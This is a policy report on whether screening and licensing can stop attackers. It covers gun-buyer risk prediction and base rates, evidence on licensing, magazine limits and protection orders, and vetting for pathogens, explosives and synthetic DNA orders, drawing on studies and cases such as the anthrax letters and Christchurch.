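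| Future attackers in the group | Chance that a flagged person is one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 50 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 percent |

Even at 99.9 percent accuracy, the test would flag about 10,000 harmless buyers. To flag as many dangerous buyers as harmless ones, it could wrongly flag only about one in every million harmless buyers.

Real predictions are much less accurate than this. Laqueur, Smirniotis and McCort (2024), in *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns*, trained a model on California's records of 7.8 million gun transactions. It used 81 facts about the buyer, the gun, the dealer and the neighbourhood to predict whether police would recover the gun in connection with a violent crime within a year. Police did so after 0.03 percent of the transactions. At its default setting, the model flagged 66 percent of those transactions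 and cleared 88 percent of the rest. With the same accuracy, a test of the 10 million imaginary buyers would miss three or four of the ten attackers and flag 1.2 million harmless people.

Even this comparison overstates how well the model would identify attackers, because violent-crime guns were more than 250 times as common in the California data as attackers are in the example. The model therefore had far more cases to learn from. It also predicted what would happen to the gun rather than what the buyer would do, and someone else might have stolen or bought the gun before the crime.

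*Machine Learning Analysis of Handgun Transactions to Predict Firearm Suicide Risk* (Laqueur, Smirniotis and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier model of suicide risk by the same three researchers and a colleague. The 5 percent of handgun transactions that the model rated riskiest included 39 percent of those followed by a firearm suicide within a year, but only about one in 200 of the flagged transactions was followed by a suicide. The article's summary mistakenly states that close to 40 percent of the riskiest transactions ended in suicide. Of the 35 transactions with the very highest scores, 24 were followed by a firearm suicide within a year, but they made up only 2 percent of all such cases.

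Psychiatrists who examine people in person also struggle to predict violence. Swanson and colleagues describe a study from the early 1990s in which psychiatrists' predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss. Structured tools do better. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* cites a review in which typically about 41 percent of the people a tool rated high-risk went on to be violent. But the people those tools assess commit violence of some kind far more often than gun buyers commit mass murder. In *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, Roychowdhury and Adshead (2014) report the objection that even a highly accurate tool produces many false alarms when violence is rare.

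### What to do with a flag

False alarms matter less if a flag leads to further inquiry instead of a refusal. A suspicious mammogram, for example, leads to a biopsy before any surgery. For their suicide model, Laqueur and colleagues suggest giving prevention leaflets to buyers at moderately high risk, sending letters to those at higher risk, and investigating only the few with the highest scores, possibly to seek an extreme risk protection order. California has tried sending letters to suspected straw purchasers during its ten-day waiting period. Recipients reported more guns stolen but were just as likely to collect the guns they had bought.

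A second inquiry that was also 99 percent accurate would reduce the 100,000 harmless suspects to about 1,000 if its errors were independent of the first test's. In practice, an investigator would look at many of the same facts and would often suspect the same harmless people.

Warnings also help only if someone acts on them, and police don't have to follow up on the alerts they already get about denied purchases. In the Boulder case, the Department of Homeland Security received an automatic email about the attempted purchase within minutes. CPR News found no indication that immigration officers acted on it in the six months before the attack. A local congressman, apparently unaware of the email, later suggested that such an alert might have prevented the attack.

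An inquiry is more likely to identify a dangerous person when it starts from a specific threat, because dangerous people are much more common among those who make threats than among gun buyers in general. But the police may still decide that a threat isn't specific enough. According to the Sun Journal, they didn't seek an order against the future Buffalo gunman, apparently because he hadn't named a target.

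## Do stricter licensing and other controls stop more mass shooters?

Gun licensing may well prevent some mass shootings. American states that make buyers apply to the police in person have fewer mass shootings than other states, even after researchers adjust for other differences. But mass shootings are so rare that the size of the effect is uncertain, and licensed owners have carried out several of the worst recent attacks outside the United States. The evidence for limiting magazine size, which doesn't require judging the buyer, is about as good as the evidence for licensing.

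### What a licence adds to a records check

Under positive vetting, an applicant has to satisfy an official that he should have a gun. In New Zealand he takes a safety course, police interview him and inspect his gun storage, and two referees have to vouch for him. Germany and Sweden require a reason, such as hunting or target shooting, and some proof of it, such as a hunting exam or membership of a club. Austria requires a psychological test for handguns. Many licences also expire, so the authorities reassess the owner after a few years.

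American licensing is usually less demanding. *The Case for Firearm Licensing* (2020), a guide from the gun-control group Giffords Law Center, lists personal contact with the police, fingerprints, safety courses and an expiration date among the elements of licensing. Few states have all of them, and applicants don't normally have to explain why they want a gun. A state that demanded a reason would probably lose in court, since the Supreme Court in *Bruen* struck down New York's rule that people show a special need to carry a gun in public.

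Even the American version of licensing could stop someone whom a dealer's check would approve. It takes longer, the applicant has to meet a police officer who may know something about him, and it covers private sales because the seller has to see a permit. It might also deter a young man who doesn't want to explain himself. These effects are plausible, but researchers have mostly measured whether states with licensing have fewer shootings, and they can't tell which part of the process is responsible for any difference.

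### What happened in states with licensing

Daniel Webster and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published the best-known study in 2020. According to Insurance Journal's *Firearm Purchaser Licensing Laws Linked To Fewer Fatal Mass Shootings* (2020), they collected 604 shootings that killed at least four people in 45 states between 1984 and 2017, excluding those connected to gangs or drugs. Most came from homicide reports that police send to the FBI. Those reports missed some famous attacks, including Sandy Hook, so the researchers added 33 shootings from other databases. They compared each state's yearly rate of shootings with its gun laws, adjusting for demographics, the economy, alcohol consumption, overdose deaths and national trends.

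States that required an in-person application or fingerprints had an estimated 56 percent fewer fatal mass shootings. Requiring background checks on private sales but no licence made no significant difference, and neither did concealed-carry laws or gun bans for people with violent misdemeanour convictions. The 56 percent figure includes domestic shootings, which accounted for 842 of the 2,976 deaths, as well as attacks in public places.

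*Policy Solutions to Address Mass Shootings* (Rocque, Duwe and colleagues, 2021) describes a second study, which the team, including James Alan Fox, had published in 2020. The team tested eight kinds of state law against 155 mass public shootings. The table compares the two studies.

| | Webster and colleagues | Rocque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1984–2017 | 1976–2018 |
| Attacks | 604, including family killings | 155, all in public places |
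| Licensing states (latest list) | Connecticut, Hawaii, Iowa, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York | California, Connecticut, Hawaii, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Rhode Island |
| Licensing | 56 percent fewer shootings | 60 percent lower odds of a shooting in a given year |
| Checks on private sales | No significant link | No significant link |
| Magazine bans | Fewer shootings and deaths, but estimates varied | 38 percent fewer deaths per shooting, no link with the number of shootings |

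The agreement on licensing is encouraging and a little surprising, because the teams defined licensing differently. Webster's group defined it by how the buyer applied, and the other team by whether the permit covered every type of gun. But only four states are on both lists, and those four, Connecticut, Hawaii, Massachusetts and New Jersey, differ from Texas or Alabama in many ways besides their gun laws. Most of the states on Webster's list also had licensing before 1984, so the data for those states include no period without it for comparison.

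Later research also links stricter laws to fewer shootings, but it does not settle the question. *Preventable tragedies*, by Wippell, Haynie and Riedman, found that states had significantly fewer school shootings in the year after they tightened their gun laws, according to ICPSR's *Stricter gun laws, safer schools* (2026). The study covered all kinds of shootings at schools from 2000 to 2019, most of which were very different from Uvalde. Bearing Arms' *Study Claims Stricter Gun Laws Reduce School Shootings* (2026) attacks the study from a gun-rights position. Its best point is one the researchers themselves acknowledge, that school shootings are rare, few states adopted some of the policies, and the study can show only a correlation.

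### Too few attacks to measure

The 50 states had 155 mass public shootings over 43 years, an average of about one per state every 14 years. If attacks happen at random times, an average state that introduces licensing would have about a 49 percent chance of no attack in the following decade even if the law did nothing, and about a 70 percent chance if it halved the risk. A decade without an attack is therefore almost no evidence of whether the law works. *US States with poor social health outcomes and more firearms*, a comparison of states, found two with no mass shootings in the years it covered. One was Hawaii, which has some of the strictest gun laws in the country, and the other was North Dakota, which has no licensing.

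Pooling all the states helps, but the estimate is still imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 60 percent estimate runs from 32 to 76 percent. At that precision, an estimated reduction smaller than about 40 percent would not have been statistically significant. So if licensing truly caused a 20 percent reduction, this method could have detected it only by exaggerating it to at least twice its size. *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* (Murphy and Morral, 2026) describes this as a general problem in gun research. When events are rare, a study may miss a real effect, overstate it, or get its direction wrong.

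They also point out that states often pass several related laws within a few years. If a state introduces permits and magazine limits together and its shootings decline, a statistical model can't easily separate the effect of one law from that of the other.

The RAND Corporation, where both of them work, has reviewed this research for a decade and is cautious about it. In 2023 its researchers told Governing that only one policy, a ban on high-capacity magazines, had even limited evidence of reducing mass public shootings. The newest edition of the review adds permits, according to Napoletano (2026) in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*. "Limited" is the weakest grade that RAND gives to a positive finding. Williams, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, written for a gun-rights organisation, argues that nobody should trust the review because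 a foundation that favours gun control pays for it. RAND does name that foundation, Arnold Ventures, as the review's funder. But the review rates the evidence for most of the laws that gun-control campaigners want after mass shootings as inconclusive, and a review designed to please them would presumably have been more favourable.

### Better evidence on ordinary homicide

There are thousands of gun homicides a year, so researchers can measure a law's effect on them more easily than its effect on mass shootings. RAND (2026) says its latest review, which covers 207 studies, made it more confident that permit laws may reduce homicide. It rates the evidence that dealers' background checks reduce gun homicides one grade higher, as moderate.

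Even here the findings are less solid than campaigners suggest. Missouri repealed its permit law in 2007, and Webster (2022) cites an estimate that gun homicides then rose by 27 percent. He also reports that a study linked the repeal to an 18 percent rise in homicides without guns. Making handguns easier to buy shouldn't increase killings without guns, so it's more likely that Missouri was becoming more violent for other reasons. If so, the repeal caused only part of the rise in gun homicides.

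*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* looks at changes within each state over time, to avoid comparing very different states. It finds that permit laws are associated with lower gun homicide rates, but notes that the cause could run the other way, because states where homicide is already falling may be more willing to pass such laws.

A law could also reduce ordinary homicide without reducing mass shootings, or do the reverse. Permits that cover private sales might make guns harder to get for someone who relies on friends or street sellers, but a mass shooter with a clean record and months to prepare can apply for a permit.

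Canada has tried most elements of positive vetting nationwide. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* covers 1974 to 2020, when the country introduced licences, reference checks, psychological questionnaires and waiting periods. Mass homicides gradually declined, but the study found no distinguishable drop after these measures. After the reforms of the 1980s, mass homicides with guns increased relative to those by other methods, which the article suggests may reflect changes in criminal behaviour. These results are disappointing for supporters of licensing, but they are weak evidence against it because Canada has far fewer people than the United States and the study included few attacks.

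### Attackers who had licences

The seven attacks below show what licensing can miss. They can't show how often it works, because the people it stopped aren't in the record, which is also true of American background checks.

| Attack | People killed | Legal access to guns | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo and Utøya, 2011 | 77, of whom 69 were on the island | Rifle for hunting, pistol through a shooting club | Norway banned many semi-automatic hunting rifles, from 2021 |
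| Christchurch, 2019 | 51 | Standard firearms licence | New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns in 2019 and opened a gun register in 2023 |
| Hamburg, 2023 | Six, and an unborn child | Sport shooter's permit | Germany widened its checks with security agencies in 2024 |
| Prague, 2023 | 14 at the university | Gun licence | Czech owners need a medical examination every five years instead of ten, from 2026 |
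| Örebro, 2025 | 10 | Licences for hunting rifles | The Swedish government announced limits on semi-automatic hunting rifles |
| Graz, 2025 | 10 | Weapons card, after a psychological test | Austria raised age limits and lengthened the wait for a first gun |
| Bondi Beach, 2025 | 15 | One gunman's licence | New South Wales capped the number of guns per owner, and the federal government set up a buyback |

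The Norwegian attacker's case shows that requiring gun buyers to give a reason and complete training may do little to hinder a patient attacker. By his own account, he tried and failed to buy weapons illegally in Prague, then went home and bought them legally. He said he wanted the rifle for hunting deer, and he attended a pistol club's training sessions until he qualified for a handgun.

#### Christchurch

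The Christchurch gunman, an Australian, applied for a New Zealand firearms licence in September 2017, soon after moving to the country, and had it by November. The Royal Commission of Inquiry's *Consolidated findings* say that public agencies had no information that should have alerted them to the attack, apart from an email he sent just before it. A search of records would therefore have found no warning signs, and the interviews with him and his referees were the best chance to recognise that he was dangerous.

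Applicants needed two referees, one of whom was supposed to be a partner or close relative. He named a friend from online gaming and the friend's parent. The friend wrote that they had known each other for ten years and had a good relationship, but Newshub (2020) reported that the two had spent only 21 days together. The vetting officer in Dunedin didn't ask him how well he knew his referees, according to Sporting Shooters' *The Royal Commission of Inquiry*, an angry summary by a gun owners' group. The interviews also took place in an unusual order.

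The Royal Commission found that police did not meet the required standards. Their manuals gave no coherent guidance on applicants who had no close relative able to attend an interview, their licensing staff had no systematic training, and nobody properly considered whether the man's two referees knew him well enough.

Newshub took the report to mean that the attack might well not have happened if officials had dealt with the country's lax gun laws earlier. But the report found only that mistakes were made in the licensing process, not that a better process would have ended in a refusal. If police had insisted on hearing from a relative in Australia, that relative might have raised concerns or might have described a quiet man who liked travelling. The attacker might also have found a more convincing friend to vouch for him.

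The weapons rules failed more clearly. A standard licence let him buy semi-automatic rifles only with small magazines, but anyone could buy large magazines separately. He combined the two to get a weapon that was supposed to require a special endorsement and stricter vetting. Parliament banned most semi-automatic guns within a month of the attack and later shortened first licences from ten years to five.

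#### Hamburg and Graz

In Hamburg, the authorities got a warning in time and followed it up. The gunman received his permit in December 2022. The next month, someone wrote anonymously to the weapons authority that he might be mentally ill and was angry at religious groups, including the Jehovah's Witnesses, to whom he had once belonged. Two officers visited him unannounced in February. He cooperated, and they gave him a verbal warning after finding one cartridge outside his gun safe. A month later he shot people at a Jehovah's Witnesses meeting.

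He had published a strange book about God and was selling it online, but the officers didn't find it when they searched. German law requires a psychological assessment from people under 25 who want their first gun, and he was 35. The authority could have ordered one if facts cast doubt on his fitness, but it decided that an anonymous letter and a polite interview were not enough. American police would have had less power to look into him. It's hard to call the German decision unreasonable given what the authority knew, which is why the case is so discouraging for positive vetting.

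The Graz shooting was more like the American record failures. The 21-year-old who attacked his former school in June 2025 had passed the psychological test for a weapons card. Four years earlier, the Austrian army had found him psychologically unfit for military service, but privacy rules kept it from telling the weapons authority. Austria has since allowed the two to share such results. It also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 21 to 25 and extended the wait for a first gun from three days to four weeks.

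The age limit would have stopped him from buying a pistol legally even if nobody had recognised that he was dangerous, though he could probably still have bought his shotgun. The limit also makes every law-abiding Austrian aged 21 to 24 wait.

#### Bondi Beach

On December 14, 2025, a father and son shot people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father had a New South Wales gun licence and six registered guns. The son had none, but Australia's domestic intelligence agency had examined him in 2019 because of his associates and concluded that he posed no continuing threat. The father's licence, like the background check in the Sandy Hook case, concerned only one person, though two could use the guns. An official who vetted only the father could therefore have found him suitable without considering the son's security file.

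New South Wales responded within two weeks by limiting most owners to four guns, with higher limits for farmers and some others, and making licences expire sooner. The gun limits will do little against an attack like this one, because two men with four guns are still well armed. More frequent renewal is better suited to preventing one, especially if the police use it to ask who else lives in the house.

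The Queenslander's *'Something has failed'* (2026) described a parliamentary push in November 2026 to repeal gun restrictions passed after the attack, which a survivor opposed at a public hearing. A royal commission on antisemitism is also under way, but its report will be late (SBS News, *Antisemitism royal commission to report later than planned*, 2026).

### Delays and longer checks for young buyers

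A waiting period makes every buyer wait a few days between paying for a gun and taking it home. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) compared American states as they adopted and dropped such laws between 1970 and 2014, and estimated that the delays reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent and also reduced gun suicides. RAND now rates the evidence as moderate for total homicides and gun suicides, and limited for gun homicides.

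Waiting periods help because some people who want to kill someone, or themselves, no longer want to a few days later. Few mass shooters act on that kind of impulse. CNA found an average of nearly two months between purchase and attack, which leaves ample time for a ten-day delay, though a long wait might occasionally give someone time to notice and call the police. No study has shown that waiting periods prevent mass shootings.

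Buyers under 21 have faced longer checks since 2022. NICS examiners contact state juvenile justice and mental health agencies and the local police, and take extra time if they find something that might disqualify the buyer. These checks find records that an ordinary search would miss, and they have blocked hundreds of sales. Many of the deadliest school shooters who bought their own guns were 18 or 19.

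But the extra days help an examiner only if there is a disqualification to find. A call to the local police might have turned up the Buffalo gunman's psychiatric evaluation, but the evaluation wouldn't have barred him from buying a gun. Florida took a simpler approach after Parkland by raising the minimum age for buying any gun to 21. RAND finds good evidence that higher age limits reduce gun suicides among young people, but not that they reduce mass shootings.

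### Court orders after a threat

An extreme risk protection order lets a court act on a threat that has not led to a conviction or commitment. Police officers, and in many states relatives, can ask a judge to find that a person is dangerous. The judge can issue a short order immediately, then hold a hearing and impose a longer one, typically for up to a year. The order requires the person to give up his guns and bars him from buying more. As of 2024, 21 states and Washington, D.C., had such laws, according to *Extreme risk protection orders and firearm violence* (Rochford and Ashok, 2026). *Extreme risk protection orders in King County, Washington* notes that legislatures have typically passed them in response to mass shootings.

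Zeoli and colleagues (2022) read 6,787 petitions from six states and found that 662 of them, about 10 percent, involved a threat to kill at least three people. K-12 schools were the most common target. Judges granted temporary orders for 93 percent of these 662 petitions, and final orders for 84 percent of those that reached a final hearing.

Nobody knows how many of the 662 would have carried out an attack. If one in a hundred of these threats was serious and the orders stopped all of those, they prevented six or seven attacks, compared with fewer than ten mass public shootings a year in the whole country. If it was one in a thousand, they may have prevented none. An earlier California study by Wintemute and colleagues followed 21 cases of threatened mass shootings and found that none of the attacks had happened, but that result would also be likely if every threat had been empty.

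Rocque and colleagues found no link between these laws and mass public shootings, but their data end in 2018 and nearly all the laws date from 2016 or later. The study therefore had little chance of detecting a link. RAND's latest review found limited evidence that the orders reduce suicide.

The orders also depend on somebody asking for one, which nobody did in Buffalo. Some officials object to them in principle, because a person can lose his guns before he can answer the accusation. In Colorado, many counties have declared themselves "Second Amendment sanctuaries" in protest. *Petitions for Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Second Amendment Sanctuary Status* reports that many of these counties still use the orders, though in low numbers. Even opponents therefore seem to accept them in some cases.

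### Limiting the weapon

If officials can't reliably identify future attackers, they can try to limit what any buyer can do. A ban on magazines that hold more than ten rounds makes a shooter reload more often, which may give people a few seconds to run. In the study by Rocque and colleagues, shootings in states with such bans had 38 percent fewer deaths and 77 percent fewer non-fatal injuries. The confidence intervals are wide (12 to 57 percent for deaths and 43 to 91 percent for injuries), so the warning about exaggerated effects applies here too.

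The criminologist Gary Kleck argues that a ban on large magazines wouldn't stop anyone determined to shoot a lot of people, because these magazines are rare in mass shootings and most attackers bring several magazines anyway. Rocque and colleagues partly agree. They say research has not found bystanders or police intervening while a shooter reloads, and they call the mechanism by which bans would work "somewhat unclear". Kleck's objection is strongest against the claim that bans prevent attacks, and their study didn't find that bans do. His objection is less convincing about the number of victims, since people can escape while the gunman reloads even if nobody tackles him.

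The evidence for bans on so-called assault weapons is weaker. Neither of the two main studies found that they reduce mass shootings, whether after accounting for magazine limits or in a separate test. Legislators often define these rifles partly by features such as a flash suppressor or a telescoping stock, which do little to make a gun deadlier. Smoking Gun (2026), a gun-control campaign, points out that all ten of the highest-casualty American mass shootings since 2016 involved both an assault weapon and high-capacity magazines. But shooters who want to kill as many people as possible may choose such weapons, and the figure can't separate the effect of the rifle from that of the magazine or the shooter's intentions.

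Rhode Island's ban on assault weapons took effect on July 1, 2026. Virginia's was due to start the same day, but two state judges issued injunctions against it. The federal ban of 1994 let people keep the guns they already owned, so it was a poor test of what would happen in a country without those weapons. New Zealand, by contrast, paid owners to hand in the guns it banned.

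## How well does vetting work for pathogens, explosives and synthetic DNA?

Governments vet people who handle dangerous pathogens and explosives more strictly than they vet American gun buyers, but nobody knows how many attacks this has prevented. The hardest person to stop is an authorised insider who has the right job and training but turns out to be dangerous. Companies that make synthetic DNA check each order as well as the customer, so they can reserve their closest scrutiny for the few risky orders.

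Past attacks with germs and chemicals have killed fewer people than the worst shootings. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, while the Las Vegas gunman killed 60. But a contagious pathogen could spread far beyond its first victims, so one failed check could matter more than many successful ones. Suppose ten people try to get such a pathogen, and a check has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one gets through.

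### Who may work with dangerous pathogens

The United States keeps a list of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that it considers severe threats to health or agriculture, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. A laboratory that wants to hold any of them must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. Each person who will have access to them also needs approval.

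A registered laboratory must first identify the person as having a legitimate need for access, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. The applicant then sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI. Analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases to decide whether the applicant is a "restricted person", according to the FBI's overview of the process. The CDC or the Department of Agriculture then grants or denies access. The laboratory therefore does some positive vetting before the FBI looks for disqualifying records, and the applicant does not get access by default after three days if the search is unfinished.

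The disqualifications are mostly the same as those for gun buyers, but they also cover members of terrorist organisations and most citizens of countries that the US government designates as sponsors of terrorism. Officials may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power, even without a charge. The list leaves out misdemeanour domestic violence and restraining orders, which do disqualify gun buyers, so a man convicted of hitting his wife can't buy a pistol but isn't automatically barred from working with anthrax.

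In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 active assessments of individuals and denied access to 18 people. Approvals last at most three years, so the programme presumably decides about 3,000 cases a year, which would make the refusal rate around 0.6 percent. Agencies refused 1.7 percent of gun applications in 2021. The programme's rate is probably lower because of who applies, since few laboratories would hire a fugitive or submit his fingerprints to the FBI.

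The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* says the checks are meant to keep these materials from people who might intend to misuse them. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General inspected the FBI's part of the work and found effective management controls and a clear standard for access. Those findings concern how well the checks were administered, and a database search that turns up no felony conviction can't establish what a scientist intends to do.

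No publicly known biological attack in the United States since 2001 has used material from a registered laboratory. This is encouraging but weak evidence that vetting works. Even if vetting did nothing and such attacks happened at random once every 25 years on average, there would be about a 37 percent chance of having none in a 25-year period.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. The attacks killed five people and sickened 17, according to the Justice Department. Truthout's *DOJ, FBI Close Investigation Into 2001 Anthrax Attacks* reported that the department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. He had killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors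 charged him, so the case never went to trial.

Part of that evidence was scientific. Investigators used methods developed for the case to trace the spores to a particular flask at his laboratory, according to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), as quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010). Other people had access to the flask, so even a perfect match could not have identified the culprit. The summary also explains why investigators ruled out another scientist, whom they had pursued publicly for years. The government had paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

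In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but less conclusive than the Justice Department had claimed. It said their origin could not be determined from the science alone. The FBI and the Justice Department replied that their conclusion rested on the whole investigation, including the scientist's late hours alone in the laboratory and his emails. The committee had not examined that other evidence, so its report weakened the case against him but did not clear him.

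An insider still most likely sent the anthrax letters. The committee confirmed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories used for research, so the sender probably had access to a laboratory or help from someone who did.

The FBI did not yet vet individual scientists when the letters were mailed. Congress created the list of restricted persons a few weeks later, in the USA PATRIOT Act, and ordered the FBI checks in 2002. The Fort Detrick scientist kept working with dangerous pathogens for several years after the checks began, so he must have passed one. If the Justice Department is right that he mailed the letters, the FBI approved the person whose attack had led to the checks.

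A broader inquiry might have stopped him. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, which read his medical records with a court's permission, reported in 2011 that he had a long history of serious mental illness. The panel concluded that this history should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, and that officials could have found it before the attacks if they had looked. But the panel was judging in hindsight, after the FBI had accused him, and most scientists who have seen a psychiatrist are no danger to anyone.

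The government extended the vetting. An executive order in 2010 required officials to identify the most dangerous select agents, and a 2012 rule put anthrax and about a dozen others in a group called Tier 1. Laboratories must now assess whether a person is suitable before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, keep assessing everyone with access, and arrange for staff to report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues. The 2012 rule also made approvals expire after three years instead of five.

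Such continuing assessment addresses a weakness of one-off checks that the Lewiston gunman's case also showed. A colleague may notice that someone has become erratic long before a court does. But in 2009 the government's advisory board on biosecurity advised against a formal national reliability programme, partly because there was little evidence that such programmes identify dangerous people. These programmes may also discourage staff from seeking treatment for fear of losing their careers. Laboratories can limit the harm from a mistaken approval by restricting who works alone and recording who enters which room. Stock counts help less with bacteria, which multiply, than with dynamite.

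### Explosives and nerve gas

Explosives licensing works similarly. The Safe Explosives Act, which Congress passed in November 2002, requires anyone who receives explosives to have a federal licence or permit, with a few exceptions. Previously, many people could buy explosives within their own state without a federal permit. ATF runs background checks on the managers who control the explosives and the employees who handle them, takes the managers' fingerprints and photographs, and inspects the storage. An occasional user can get a limited permit for up to six purchases a year. As with pathogens, the disqualifications resemble those for guns, but without the domestic-violence entries.

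The licence makes it hard for a stranger to buy dynamite, but it covers only what the law defines as explosives. The men who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, killing 168 people, relied mainly on ordinary farm and industrial supplies and stole some commercial explosives from a quarry. The Norwegian attacker of 2011 registered a farming business, which gave him a credible reason to buy materials for the bomb he set off in Oslo. In 2007 Congress ordered a register of people who buy one common fertiliser, but the Department of Homeland Security still had no final rule more than a decade later. The effect of licensing is hard to measure because large bombings are even rarer than mass shootings.

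A well-funded group can get past checks on individuals more easily than a lone attacker can. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 14, including a woman who died of her injuries in 2020. The group had recruited science graduates, and a chemist with a master's degree led its work on nerve agents. It bought chemicals and equipment through companies it controlled. A supplier checking one of these companies would have found a registered business with qualified staff, as it would when checking an honest customer.

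The group's activities provided better clues. Neighbours complained about fumes near its compound in July 1994, and police later found sarin residue in the soil there. The police were slow to move against a recognised religious organisation, and Japan outlawed making sarin only in April 1995, after the subway attack.

Aum's biological programme failed. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but they used an animal vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The group had money and members with university degrees, but it lacked a dangerous strain and the skill to use one. This is an argument for controlling strains, whatever the limits of vetting people.

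### Checking the customer and the DNA

Controls on stored pathogens matter less if someone can build a pathogen from its genetic code. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* explains that synthetic DNA and RNA can make this possible without a living sample. The great majority of orders are for harmless work, such as making vaccines and diagnostic tests, some of which requires sequences from dangerous pathogens. In 2006 a newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) list this among the episodes that showed existing safeguards were weak. Suppliers began screening orders in the late 2000s.

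Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. A sequence that matches is called a "sequence of concern", and the supplier then checks the customer much more closely. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compared four sets of rules from 2024 and found broad agreement on this two-level approach. The table summarises typical requirements.

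| Subject of the check | Every order | Orders with a sequence of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, organisation and contact details, usually with a search of sanctions lists | Stronger proof, such as a video call or an official ID |
| Legitimacy | No further check | Employer, research record and any permits |
| Purpose | No further check | A written description, often with approval from a biosafety officer |

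Sequence screening can catch a dangerous order from a customer with a clean record, but it can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist who orders the same DNA. Suppliers can also screen customers, which can expose an invented company or a buyer with no laboratory, but relying on this alone would mean investigating thousands of people who want nothing dangerous. Using the sequence to decide whom to investigate eases the base-rate problem that makes it so hard to pick out future attackers among gun buyers.

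The drawback is that the supplier looks closely at a customer only if the software flags the order. If the software misses a dangerous sequence, the buyer faces only the basic identity check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software flags 90 percent of dangerous orders and the supplier then refuses 80 percent of the malicious customers behind them. Together the two checks stop 72 percent of dangerous orders. Improving only one check has limited value because the other still lets some orders through.

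AI tools that design proteins could make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four recently updated screening tools against this threat and found that two were already robust and the other two improved after upgrades.

Judging the customer may be the harder task. Carter and colleagues report that customers often write only "research purposes" when asked what an order is for. A detailed answer doesn't always help, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about the legitimate uses of another. Email addresses are poor evidence too. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that genuine researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal accounts even when they work for a well-established university. Searches of sanctions lists confuse people with similar names, as gun checks do. Some suppliers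 also worry about offending customers by asking them to prove they are legitimate.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, has written standard forms to make these decisions easier. If a biosafety officer at the customer's institution has approved the work, the supplier doesn't have to judge its purpose independently. This is sensible because the officer, unlike the supplier, knows the laboratory. In an early draft, the organisation expected such approval from every established institution, but it then learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. The new version lets them offer other evidence, such as publications, grants or business plans.

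These measures would do little to stop an insider. The Fort Detrick scientist had an employer, a publication record and a professional reason to work with anthrax, so he would have met nearly every test of legitimacy. A second signature might have stopped him if the colleague signing had asked why he needed a particular order. But a busy officer who has known a scientist for 20 years will usually sign without asking.

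### What the rules require in December 2026

The White House issued a new policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA orders on November 5, 2026, and it will take full effect in October 2027. It replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers to certify themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers on a public list. To be listed, suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with an approved tool. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the tools.

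The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The machine must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. A check only at the sale of the machine would, like a gun check, miss what the buyer does later, but this check applies each time someone uses the machine. Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These details come from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

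NTI's main complaint is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. That is a large gap, since an estimated 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Many suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but a supplier that serves only privately funded buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The table compares the American policy with the position elsewhere, as described by Mehta and Hopkins.

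| Place | Screening rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Required for purchases by recipients of federal life sciences funding | Issued November 2026, full force October 2027 |
| European Union | Required of all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and users | Voluntary |
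| New Zealand | Required of private suppliers too | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
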